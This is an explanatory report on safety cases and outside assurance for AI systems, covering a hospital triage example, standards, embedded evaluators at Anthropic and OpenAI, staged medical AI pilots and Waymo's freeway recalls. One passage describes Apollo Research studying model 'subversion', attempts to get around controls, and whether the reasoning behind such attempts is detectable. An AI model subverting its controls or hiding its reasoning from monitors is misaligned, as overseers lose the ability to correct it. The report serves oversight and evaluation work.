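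The hospital's top claim is that the tool will not increase the number of urgent patients who end up in the slowest queue. This claim rests on four smaller ones.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The tool rarely puts urgent patients in the slowest queue | No such mistake on 1,500 past urgent cases, picked at random | The cases are independent, and later diagnoses show who was urgent |
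| 2. The tool will do as well in use as in the test | A three-month trial in which nurses couldn't see its suggestions | Nurses will enter the same details once they can see them |
| 3. Nurses correct most of its mistakes | Nurses corrected 14 of 20 planted mistakes | Real mistakes are as easy to spot as planted ones |
| 4. No single fault will harm many patients before someone notices | An alarm tracks the share of patients in each queue, and nurses practise working without the tool | A fault will visibly change those shares |

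By the rule of three, the test in claim 1 puts the tool's rate of such mistakes below about 0.2%, or six urgent patients a year. If nurses catch 70% of those mistakes, up to about two a year go uncaught. That compares well with the nurses' nine, although nine is only one year's count and their true average could easily be as low as five.

### What a case about a nurse could leave unstated

A hospital that hires a nurse relies on similar claims without writing them down. It assumes that someone who passed her exams and did well on her placements will do well on the ward. For the tool, the claim that good test results will carry over to real use has to be made separately. The nurses who wrote the test notes had to make the decision themselves. Once the tool makes a suggestion, nurses may type less or stop asking questions, and the tool would then have poorer information than it had in the test.

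The hospital also assumes that a nurse's worst mistakes will be familiar ones. She may underrate a heart attack in a young woman with unusual symptoms, but she won't send a patient to the slowest queue because the note contains a particular abbreviation. The system could make that kind of error without it appearing in any of the 1,500 test cases. Claim 1 therefore needs more evidence, such as a test in which staff reword the notes and change irrelevant details to see whether the system's suggestions change. Even that test would provide evidence only about the kinds of change that staff thought to try.

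Lastly, if an update causes the tool to ignore low blood pressure, it will do so at every desk and at every other hospital that uses it, whereas nurses on different shifts don't all start making the same mistake on the same morning. The alarm in claim 4 should detect a fault that moves many patients from one queue to another. But a fault that affects one patient in 200 would affect fewer than one a day, which is too few to stand out, and 300 over a year. The hospital could catch some of these smaller faults by rerunning a fixed set of urgent cases after every update.

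### Finding the weakest link

Claim 3 has the weakest evidence. Nurses caught 14 of 20 mistakes, so the true share they catch could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. But the safety case can still hold without this claim, because six mistakes a year would be fewer than nine even if nurses caught none of them.

Claim 2 is the weakest part of the safety case, because if it fails, the 1,500 test cases can no longer be used to put an upper limit on the tool's error rate, and only the nurses' checks are left. The three-month trial can't support the claim's main assumption, since nurses in that trial never saw the tool's suggestions. Supporting that assumption requires a period of real use in which a second nurse assesses each patient independently. Medical regulators sometimes grant permission in stages for similar reasons.

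A good safety case makes this kind of weakness easy for an outsider to find. A hospital that reported only "no serious errors in 1,500 cases" would be hiding the problem, even though the report would be true.

### What standards and assessments certify

The hospital may also point to certificates, which cover less than their names suggest.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor who certifies a company against it has checked that the company has policies for AI, assigns responsibility, assesses risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. The standard sets no maximum error rate, so a certified company could sell a poor triage tool provided it followed its own procedures. For the hospital, the supplier's certificate is some evidence that somebody will respond when a fault turns up, which supports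 claim 4, but it is hardly evidence for claim 1.

A conformity assessment checks a product against legal requirements. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classifies some uses of AI as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients. Providers of such systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. For most of the uses the Act lists, providers may carry out the assessment themselves. A triage tool that counts as a medical device usually also needs approval from an independent body under the EU's device rules.

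The Act doesn't specify how accurate a triage tool must be. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request, are meant to supply such detail, and authorities presume that a provider that follows one meets the matching legal requirement. Following ISO/IEC 42001 creates no such presumption, so it can't substitute for a harmonised standard. The standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline. The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

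An evaluation measures what a system does on a set of cases. It is the most direct evidence for claim 1, but only for the version and kinds of cases the evaluators tested. Evidence for claim 3 has to come from the hospital, because no outside body knows how its nurses behave on a busy night.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers have a harder version of the hospital's problem, because hardly anyone outside can examine their unreleased models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything that bears on safety, since some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. So the company shows the evidence to outside evaluators, who publish their conclusions.

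Until recently, developers kept firm control over what evaluators published. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) says that OpenAI reviewed and approved outside assessors' publications, and that its contracts treated results from unreleased models as confidential. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could likewise have vetoed the review, though the company removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

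In September 2026 the heads of both companies promised to give evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic started first, with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six METR staff working in the company's offices on its equipment. Anthropic cannot veto their reports (EconoTimes, 2026; Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

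OpenAI followed in November. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their work accompanies the safety cases OpenAI now writes for its own models. *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the safeguards the company applies during research, during use by staff and after release, with a review before each new stage. OpenAI wants outsiders to check whether the evidence in a safety case holds up, whether the team kept to its conditions, and whether training rewards deception.

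The terms differ between assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes further details in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
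| Access | Like an employee's, including internal tools | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and some researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, and safety-case documents |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | Its own report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |

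Apollo is studying subversion, meaning attempts by a model to get around the controls on itself or its successors. It will test four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and that the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable. This is close to a safety case, but the second and third claims depend heavily on the fourth. If a model could plan subversion without leaving visible traces, a clean record in tests and in use would be much less reassuring.

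Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. METR will search OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date for misbehaviour that the company's tests and monitors missed. It sets its own priorities within the agreed access.

### How much the assessors can see

Critics think OpenAI's programme falls well short of what its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors' scope is very narrow and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

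Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. These rules may do more damage than limits on documents, because outsiders can often find a problem most quickly by talking to an employee who knows about it, and that employee may not want the company to know they spoke.

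OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. Assessors can ask to speak to more employees. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Transluce will list what it asked for and what OpenAI declined, and an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its unredacted findings. These rights make it harder to present a narrow assessment as a broad one, though they don't give the public the missing evidence.

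### What METR added to Anthropic's August report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models. Part of the report covered how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, because a large acceleration could produce dangerous systems before anyone was ready for them. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company judged that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

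METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version gave a central estimate just below two, with the caveat that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference matters because of an early warning threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models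 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought the company had crossed it by the time the results came out in November.

A reader of the public report could not have found this. The published wording was defensible, as "fewer than ten deaths" would be if the best estimate were 9.9, but it placed the result on the reassuring side of a threshold when the evidence could barely show which side it was on.

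### Payment, and who chooses the evaluator

Outside evaluators may go easy on a company that pays them. In 2025 OpenAI offered all its assessors payment, in cash or credits for using its models, and stated that no payment depended on the results. An assessor could still worry about not being hired again. Transluce is taking no money for its pilot beyond computing costs and facilities. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that the organisation accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models.

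Declining payment removes only part of the problem. A month before the METR team moved in, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't meaningfully independent. METR discloses that some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of the companies' employees. Financial auditors face stricter rules. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can take back any authority it gives METR, whereas a bank can't dismiss the government supervisors in its offices.

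An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, shows how much it can matter how auditors are chosen, paid and checked. Factories there had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. For a random half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone.

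By that standard, the AI companies have made only part of the change. Some evaluators refuse payment, but the companies still choose them, and OpenAI must also approve the individual staff whom Transluce sends. One practical defence of this arrangement is that few people have the expertise to assess such models, many of them know one another, and nobody has yet set up a public body that could assign them. A hospital has more choice, and could ask its regulator or a professional college to pick the reviewer.

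### Redacted evidence

A published conclusion is hard to check if the evidence for it is missing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's evaluators found most informative, saying the information could help other developers speed up. Brinsa quotes METR's view that readers must rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

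Jurkovic and colleagues had worked under a veto, but nothing in their review was redacted. This is probably because the review was fairly light and based on one internal report, while the later team saw months of confidential data and interviewed researchers. Deeper access therefore gives evaluators a better basis for their conclusions but may make those conclusions harder for others to check.

One reply is that evaluators can judge the redactions. METR (2026) read the unredacted text of an earlier Anthropic report and assessed, among other things, how much the company had removed and whether its stated reasons were good. Readers then need to trust METR rather than Anthropic about the redactions. Companies also have a real interest in commercial secrecy, and in this case the secret might have helped competitors do what the report warned about. Still, if two evaluators who had seen the same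 material disagreed, an outsider could not tell which was right.

### Paperwork mistaken for evidence

Safety cases can turn into a form-filling exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet had a completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

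The hospital could easily make the same mistake. Its table of claims would look just as complete if the supplier had picked the 1,500 cases, or if the nurses had known which mistakes were planted. A reviewer who only checks that every claim has an entry in the evidence column would approve the table either way.

Good reviewers ask whether the evidence supports the claim. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a survey of Anthropic's staff about their use of the model. METR objected that the sample was small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, that had appeared since the model's release. On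 the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. An organisation that reaches the right conclusion from bad evidence may reach the wrong one about its next system.

### Putting a number on confidence

People who rely on a safety case want to know how likely its top claim is to be true. Suppose the hospital is 95% sure of each of its four claims and needs all of them to be true. The chance that at least one is false is at most 20%, so the hospital can be at least 80% sure of the whole case. If the claims are independent, the figure is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. With 20 such independent claims, it would be only 36%.

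But nobody can justify the 95% figure. Claim 1 has a statistical basis, but the hospital has no data on how nurses' notes will change once the tool is in use, so any probability for claim 2 is a guess. In 2017, NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined a dozen proposed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and found that each could give implausible results.

A safety case can be useful without an overall number. The hospital can give figures for the claims that allow them, describe its doubts about the others in words, and concentrate on the claim whose failure would do the most damage. It can also choose thresholds that don't require precise measurement. METR's best estimate was that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, but Brinsa reports that METR's evaluators wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Evidence that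 imprecise can't show whether a company is just above or just below a threshold of two. Anthropic's threshold also applies when the company expects to reach that speed, so it can act before the measurement is settled.

### Whether assurance changes decisions

Outside review has changed some documents and tests. Anthropic revised a 2025 pilot risk report several times while METR was reviewing it, and METR revised its review too. When METR criticised the survey of Anthropic's staff, it expected the company to correct the public report. OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, by training versions of it to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. The company has published how outside assessors' advice changed this procedure, and which suggestions it rejected and why.

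It is harder to find a decision that an outside review reversed. Shortly before METR published its findings on acceleration, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. METR's work may have influenced the amended filing, but Anthropic was already close to that conclusion.

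There is even less evidence that assurance prevents harm. The Gujarat experiment measured a real outcome, but in factories, where inspectors can measure pollution directly at the chimney. Nobody has run a comparable experiment with AI, and the embedded assessments are too new to have a track record. A hospital could add a little evidence by writing down its plans before an outside review, then recording what it changed afterwards and how patients fared.

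## Releasing a system in stages and withdrawing it when needed

The weakest claim in the hospital's safety case was that its triage tool would do as well in use as in the test. No test before launch can fully support that claim, and any list of possible failures will omit errors triggered by something nobody thought relevant.

Staged authorisation lets an organisation use a system without having to predict its failures. The organisation lets the system handle a limited set of cases under close supervision, collects evidence, and widens the permission if the evidence is good. It must keep the number of people exposed to failures small until it has seen enough cases.

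### Learner plates for medical AI

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare proposed this approach for medical AI in September 2026. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) had set up the commission a year earlier. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares the scheme to the L-plates that learner drivers display on their cars. Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, and the model would get fuller authorisation after it had proved safe and effective with real patients.

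The Commission also recommends monitoring AI devices for as long as they are in use, since a single approval can't cover a product that keeps changing. It wants the public to be able to look up a device's safety record and the MHRA to have stronger enforcement powers. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a summary on a health technology news site, adds that these powers would include fines. It also reports the Commission's concern that regulators know little about the risks of many AI products that reach patients, because their makers declare them Class I, the lowest-risk category.

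All of these recommendations are advice. When they came out, the government and the MHRA had promised only to consider them, and MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) says that a cross-government response will follow separately.

Jennifer Dixon, who heads the Commission's research partner, the Health Foundation, thinks the real test is whether the health service has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale needed. A staged release does little good without competent people to supervise the system. The Commission's answer, according to HTN, is to start with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. That is sensible, but those providers are probably better than average at catching a system's mistakes, so their results may be better than other hospitals should expect.

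### Utah's acne pilot

The US state of Utah already runs a scheme of this kind. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time if the regulator for that field agrees. In October 2026 it announced a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health diagnoses acne and prescribes medication without a doctor's visit. The office's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months and states that it is not an endorsement.

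*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports three stages of physician review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes them somewhat differently.

| | Bruce | The state's office |
|---|---|---|
| Before prescriptions go out | A physician approves each one for the first 100 patients | Two physicians approve each one |
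| Review afterwards | A physician reviews each decision up to the 500th patient | Physicians review decisions weekly |
| Long term | A physician checks a weekly sample | Auditors check at least 10% each month, and every reported harm or disagreement |

The office also requires the system to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and miss no "hard stops" over hundreds of cases before it can leave the first stage. A hard stop is a rule that blocks a prescription or hands the case to a person, for example because the patient is pregnant. If advancement depended only on the number of patients, a system could move to the next stage however badly it had performed.

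If the system makes no serious errors on its first 100 patients, its true rate of serious errors could still be nearly 3%, by the rule of three explained in an earlier section. After 500 patients with no serious errors, it could still be 0.6%. A system that meets the 95% benchmark by disagreeing with physicians on five of 100 patients could have a true disagreement rate of about 10%.

If the system makes a serious error in 3% of cases, about 12 of the 400 patients between the 100th and the 500th would get a badly chosen prescription before any physician looked at it. Whether the scheme is acceptable depends on what happens to those 12 people.

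It is probably acceptable for acne. The system may prescribe only creams and gels such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It may not treat children, severe cases, or anyone pregnant or breastfeeding. Patients can ask to speak to a doctor free of charge at any hour. Most wrong prescriptions would cause sore skin or waste a few weeks. A few could be worse, for instance if the system mistook another disease for acne.

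It would be reckless to use the same numbers for isotretinoin, an acne pill that can cause severe birth defects and that Nolla's system is not allowed to prescribe, or for a blood thinner, where a wrong dose can kill.

An organisation can set the size of each stage by the harm it is willing to risk. After *n* cases without a serious error, the rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3/*n*, so the next *m* cases could include about 3*m*/*n* of them. If the organisation will accept at most *K* serious errors in the next stage, *m* should be no more than *Kn*/3. Going from 100 patients to 500 would mean accepting as many as 12 serious errors. An organisation that would accept only one could add just 33 patients after the first 100, and would need about 20 stages without a serious error to reach 30,000. For a dangerous drug, it may be simpler to have a physician approve every prescription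 for years.

These sums assume that physicians recognise a serious error when they see one. The breast screening experiments showed that people who have already seen a system's answer often defer to it. If the physicians also work only from the photographs and answers that the system collected, they can't notice a question it should have asked.

Sampling is also slow to reveal rare errors. Suppose the service grows to 1,000 patients a month and makes one serious error per 500 patients. A 10% sample would include about one of these errors every five months, and in that time the errors would affect about ten patients. Complaints might reveal the problem sooner if patients can tell that something is wrong.

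### What counts as the same kind of case

A system's clean record is evidence only of how it handles similar cases. Utah has already had to adjust for this in an earlier pilot, in which a system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions written by a doctor. The system was originally due to move to lighter supervision after 250 prescriptions in total. The state changed the agreement so that supervision is relaxed separately for each group of medicines, after 250 prescriptions in that group.

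If the pilot had ten groups of equal size, the original rule would have let all of them advance after 25 cases each, even though 25 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate of about 11%. A system that is good at renewing blood pressure pills may be bad at renewing antidepressants, for reasons no pharmacist would guess.

The state also removed two drugs from Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative used for headaches, and flecainide, one of the two heart drugs that increased deaths in the trial London cited to argue against relying on plausible explanations. Utah's doctors have kept up pressure on the programme. Eleven of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter about the Doctronic pilot, which the Utah Department of Commerce answered in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026).

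### How far a system resembles a junior doctor

Hospitals give junior doctors more independence in much the same way, without listing in advance the mistakes a junior might make. A senior doctor checks everything at first, then reviews the notes afterwards, and eventually waits for the junior to call.

The comparison with a junior doctor fails partly because she keeps what she learned last month, while an update can change an AI system overnight. The 500 cases that physicians reviewed may then no longer show how the system performs.

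A junior clinician who misreads a dosing table harms only her own patients, but every copy of a system shares its flaws. Extending permission from one hospital to 50 therefore exposes about 50 times as many people to the same mistake.

Copying has an advantage too, because a correction can reach every copy within days. No medical school could retrain all its graduates that fast.

### Approving updates in advance

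Regulators of medical devices have had to decide what happens to an authorisation when the product changes. Manufacturers traditionally sought permission for each important change before making it. This is impractical for software they retrain often, but if they could change it freely, the original authorisation would mean little.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allows predetermined change control plans, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. As the Digital Medicine Society's *Artificial intelligence in software as a medical device* explains, a manufacturer submits its plan with the original application. The plan states which changes the manufacturer expects to make and how it will carry out and validate each one. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

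MPO's *Regulatory Perspectives* describes an early version of the idea, in which the agreed limits could cover a device's performance, its inputs or its intended use.

For the hospital's triage tool, a plan might let the supplier retrain the model on recent patients every three months. Before each release, the new version would have to sort a fixed set of urgent cases without putting any in the slowest queue, and do at least as well as the old version on fresh cases. Extending the tool to children or letting it assign queues without a nurse would fall outside the plan. The limits should also apply to the hospital. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, describes users who alter their local copy for a purpose the manufacturer's plan doesn't cover.

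A plan of this kind works best when the effects of a change are easy to foresee, which may not be the case with a language model. MHRA's *AI Airlock Post Market Surveillance and PCCPs Simulation Report* warns that the outputs of many modern AI systems depend on data, setting and model behaviour in ways that are hard to anticipate or trace. A supplier that replaces the underlying model with a better one may improve average performance but introduce errors on cases the old model got right. The hospital should then treat the new version as a new system, even if the supplier calls it an update.

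A hospital can save some of the work of checking an updated system by running the old and new versions on the same patients while using only the old one for care. Suppose they agree on 9,850 of 10,000 patients. Where they agree, the new version is wrong only if the old one is too, so what the hospital knows about the old version's mistakes on those cases also applies to the new one. Experts need to look closely only at the other 150. This finds errors that the update introduced, but not errors that both versions share.

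An advance plan can't replace monitoring either. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the FDA noted that the usual ways of evaluating a device give a baseline but weren't designed to predict its behaviour in changing real-world conditions. It has asked the industry how to measure that behaviour.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

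California grants permission to driverless taxi companies in stages. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) describes rules under which a company tests its cars with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to carry the public. Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars, and the company must also submit a safety case. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that crashes happen less often than about once every 17,000 miles, little more than a year's driving for an average American, so most of the evidence has to come after launch. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, offers a well-documented case of withdrawal.

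*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, describes what happened on freeways that spring.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six incidents in Phoenix in which cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
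| 18 May | Seven cars near San Francisco drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Its safety board decides on a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo begins updating the software |
| 25 June | Freeway driving begins to resume |
| 29 June | All driverless vehicles have the new software |

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. A human driver might also enter a closed lane by mistake, but seven drivers would be unlikely to do it in one area on one day. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or had failed to recognise the construction zone. The update addressed both faults and made cars slow down when they might be in such a zone. Waymo also arranged more help from remote staff. The filing lists these changes but gives no test results showing that they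 worked.

In November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get past a police traffic break. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. The DMV called the repeated incursions an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they endangered construction workers. The ban will last until Waymo shows the DMV that it has taken effective corrective action.

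Waymo then stopped using freeways in all five areas where it had used them, including those outside California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Waymo pointed out that the incidents near the Highway 101 construction site had caused no injuries or collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

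Two more recalls followed within days. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles. One was issued because vehicles entered closed freeway lanes, and the other because they failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. According to Hale (2026) in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, Waymo's filing lists 11 entries into closed lanes and includes no final fix, so the cars are staying off freeways for now.

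The DMV removed permission for one kind of road and left the cars on city streets, where their record is much longer. This restriction was better than the all-or-nothing choices that projection encourages. The April measures are harder to defend. They seem to have dealt with planned closures and missed signs, but a month later cars reached the same hazard by another route. A fix aimed at the last incident may leave the underlying weakness in place, especially when nobody knows which features of a scene the software relies on.

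Waymo responded more cautiously when one of its cars drove into a flood. On 20 April the empty car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove into it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo stopped driving that day at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. Waymo was still working on the software when it filed the report in May. Restricting what a system may do is often much quicker than repairing it, and doesn't require knowing the cause.

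### Crash rates and their limits

Waymo's overall safety record looks very good compared with that of human drivers. Its chief safety officer claimed in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) that its cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers do, a reduction of about 92%. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo had reported the same percentage earlier that year in a study of 56.7 million driverless miles, along with 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries.

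The company did these analyses itself, and they compare its cars with human drivers in general, including those who are drunk or exhausted. A careful, sober driver would be harder to beat. The 2025 study covered city streets, so it can't show how the cars compare with people on freeways.

Deaths are too rare to compare with much confidence. US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles. A California State Assembly briefing puts Waymo's driving in the state since 2023 at 61.5 million miles. Even if nobody had died in all that driving, the true rate could be about four times the national one. (Waymo's full record is longer, since it also drives in other states.)

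Crash figures also leave out dangerous behaviour that happened to hurt nobody. The chief safety officer made his claim while announcing a recall over how the cars behaved around school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a bus with flashing red lights would sometimes set off again before the lights went out, which a driver might do every day for years without hitting a child.

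Waymo's cars may well be safer than human drivers overall, and the DMV may still have been right to keep them off freeways. The ban does harm if riders switch to human drivers who crash more often. But construction workers never chose to take part in a trial, and a good average safety record elsewhere does not protect them.

### Stopping rules to set before launch

Before an organisation starts using a system, it should decide what would make it stop. Once the system is in use, staff depend on it, managers have defended it, and any single failure can look like bad luck. The supplier shouldn't set the limits alone. In Utah, companies may propose benchmarks, but the state's office and the regulator have to approve them.

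The hospital might agree on these rules for its triage tool.

| What the hospital tracks | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent patients in the slowest queue | Four in one month | Nurses go back to deciding without the tool |
| Serious errors that look alike | Two with no known cause | The tool stops handling that kind of patient |
| Share of patients in each queue | A sudden shift that nobody can explain | Nurses work without the tool until someone can |
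| Planted mistakes that nurses catch | Fewer than half | A second nurse checks every low-priority case |
| The model, the form or the patients it covers | Any change | Staff rerun the fixed cases and return to an earlier stage |

The limit of four a month is a compromise between false alarms and slow detection. Before the tool arrived, nurses put nine urgent patients a year in the slowest queue, an average of 0.75 a month. If the tool leaves that rate unchanged, there is about an 8% chance each year that at least one month will reach four by chance. With a limit of three, that figure rises to about 39%, and staff may learn to ignore the alarm. But if a fault raised the rate to three patients a month, a limit of three would catch it after about 1.7 months on average and a limit of four after about 2.8, by which time roughly three more urgent patients would have been put in the slowest queue.

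Monthly counts are slow to show a problem, so the hospital also needs a rule for errors that look alike. When five Waymo cars passed closure signs on one day in April, waiting for a monthly total would have made no sense. After two similar errors, staff can rerun the tool on past cases with the same features to find out how many other patients the fault affected.

Stopping also has to be possible in practice. In Utah, companies must report a severe harm to the state within 24 hours. Independent prescribing then halts, and physicians take charge of every case again. If a service has grown to 5,000 patients a month and two physicians must approve each prescription, it now needs 10,000 reviews a month. A company that has let its physicians go can't provide them, so a system should not expand beyond the number of cases that people could take over at short notice. Sometimes a partial stop is enough.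 California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes temporary emergency zones that driverless cars must leave and may not enter.

The rules for restarting a tool matter as much as the rules for withdrawing it, and Waymo's experience over the summer suggests they are easier to neglect. The hospital should give the decision to restart to someone who isn't responsible for the tool's savings or waiting times. The supplier should have to show that the repaired version handles both the original failures and new cases that lead to the same hazard in other ways. The tool should then return at an earlier stage of release, with its count of clean cases for that kind of patient reset to zero.

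## Public expectations, and blame and redress after a failure

Most of a hospital's patients will never read its rules for starting, stopping and restarting an AI system, however careful those rules are. They judge the system by what they have heard about AI, who runs it and what happens when it goes wrong. If it harms someone, they also want to know who will answer for the harm and whether the victim will be compensated.

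### What people say they need

Much of the recent evidence comes from Britain, where the commission on medical AI discussed in the previous section gathered opinions before making its recommendations. The UK government published this research in June 2026. The commission's open call for evidence drew 761 responses. Among patients and members of the public who replied, 77% thought the current rules were too loose or somewhat loose, while 65% of industry respondents thought they were too restrictive or somewhat restrictive. Because respondents chose to take part, the figures are better evidence of how far the two groups disagree than of national opinion.

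The charity National Voices also ran focus groups for the commission with 26 people whose views often go unheard: 11 young people, nine unpaid carers and six people with a learning disability. They wanted plain information about when AI is in use, a person to talk to and the right to opt out. They cared more about someone being accountable for harm than about a technical explanation of the system.

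The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a much larger online survey, of 8,000 members of the public and 2,027 NHS staff, from July to October 2025. It asked the public which of two statements mattered more when using AI in health care.

| First statement | Second statement | Split |
|---|---|---|
| There is a lot of evidence that AI tools work | AI tools are available quickly | 72% to 28% |
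| Strict rules are in place | Companies are encouraged to develop AI in the UK | 71% to 29% |
| A human checks the tool's outputs | People get test results as quickly as possible | 70% to 30% |
| Tools are as accurate as possible | We can explain why tools produced their results | 50% to 50% |
| People can get health advice as quickly as possible | People always get advice from a person | 45% to 55% |

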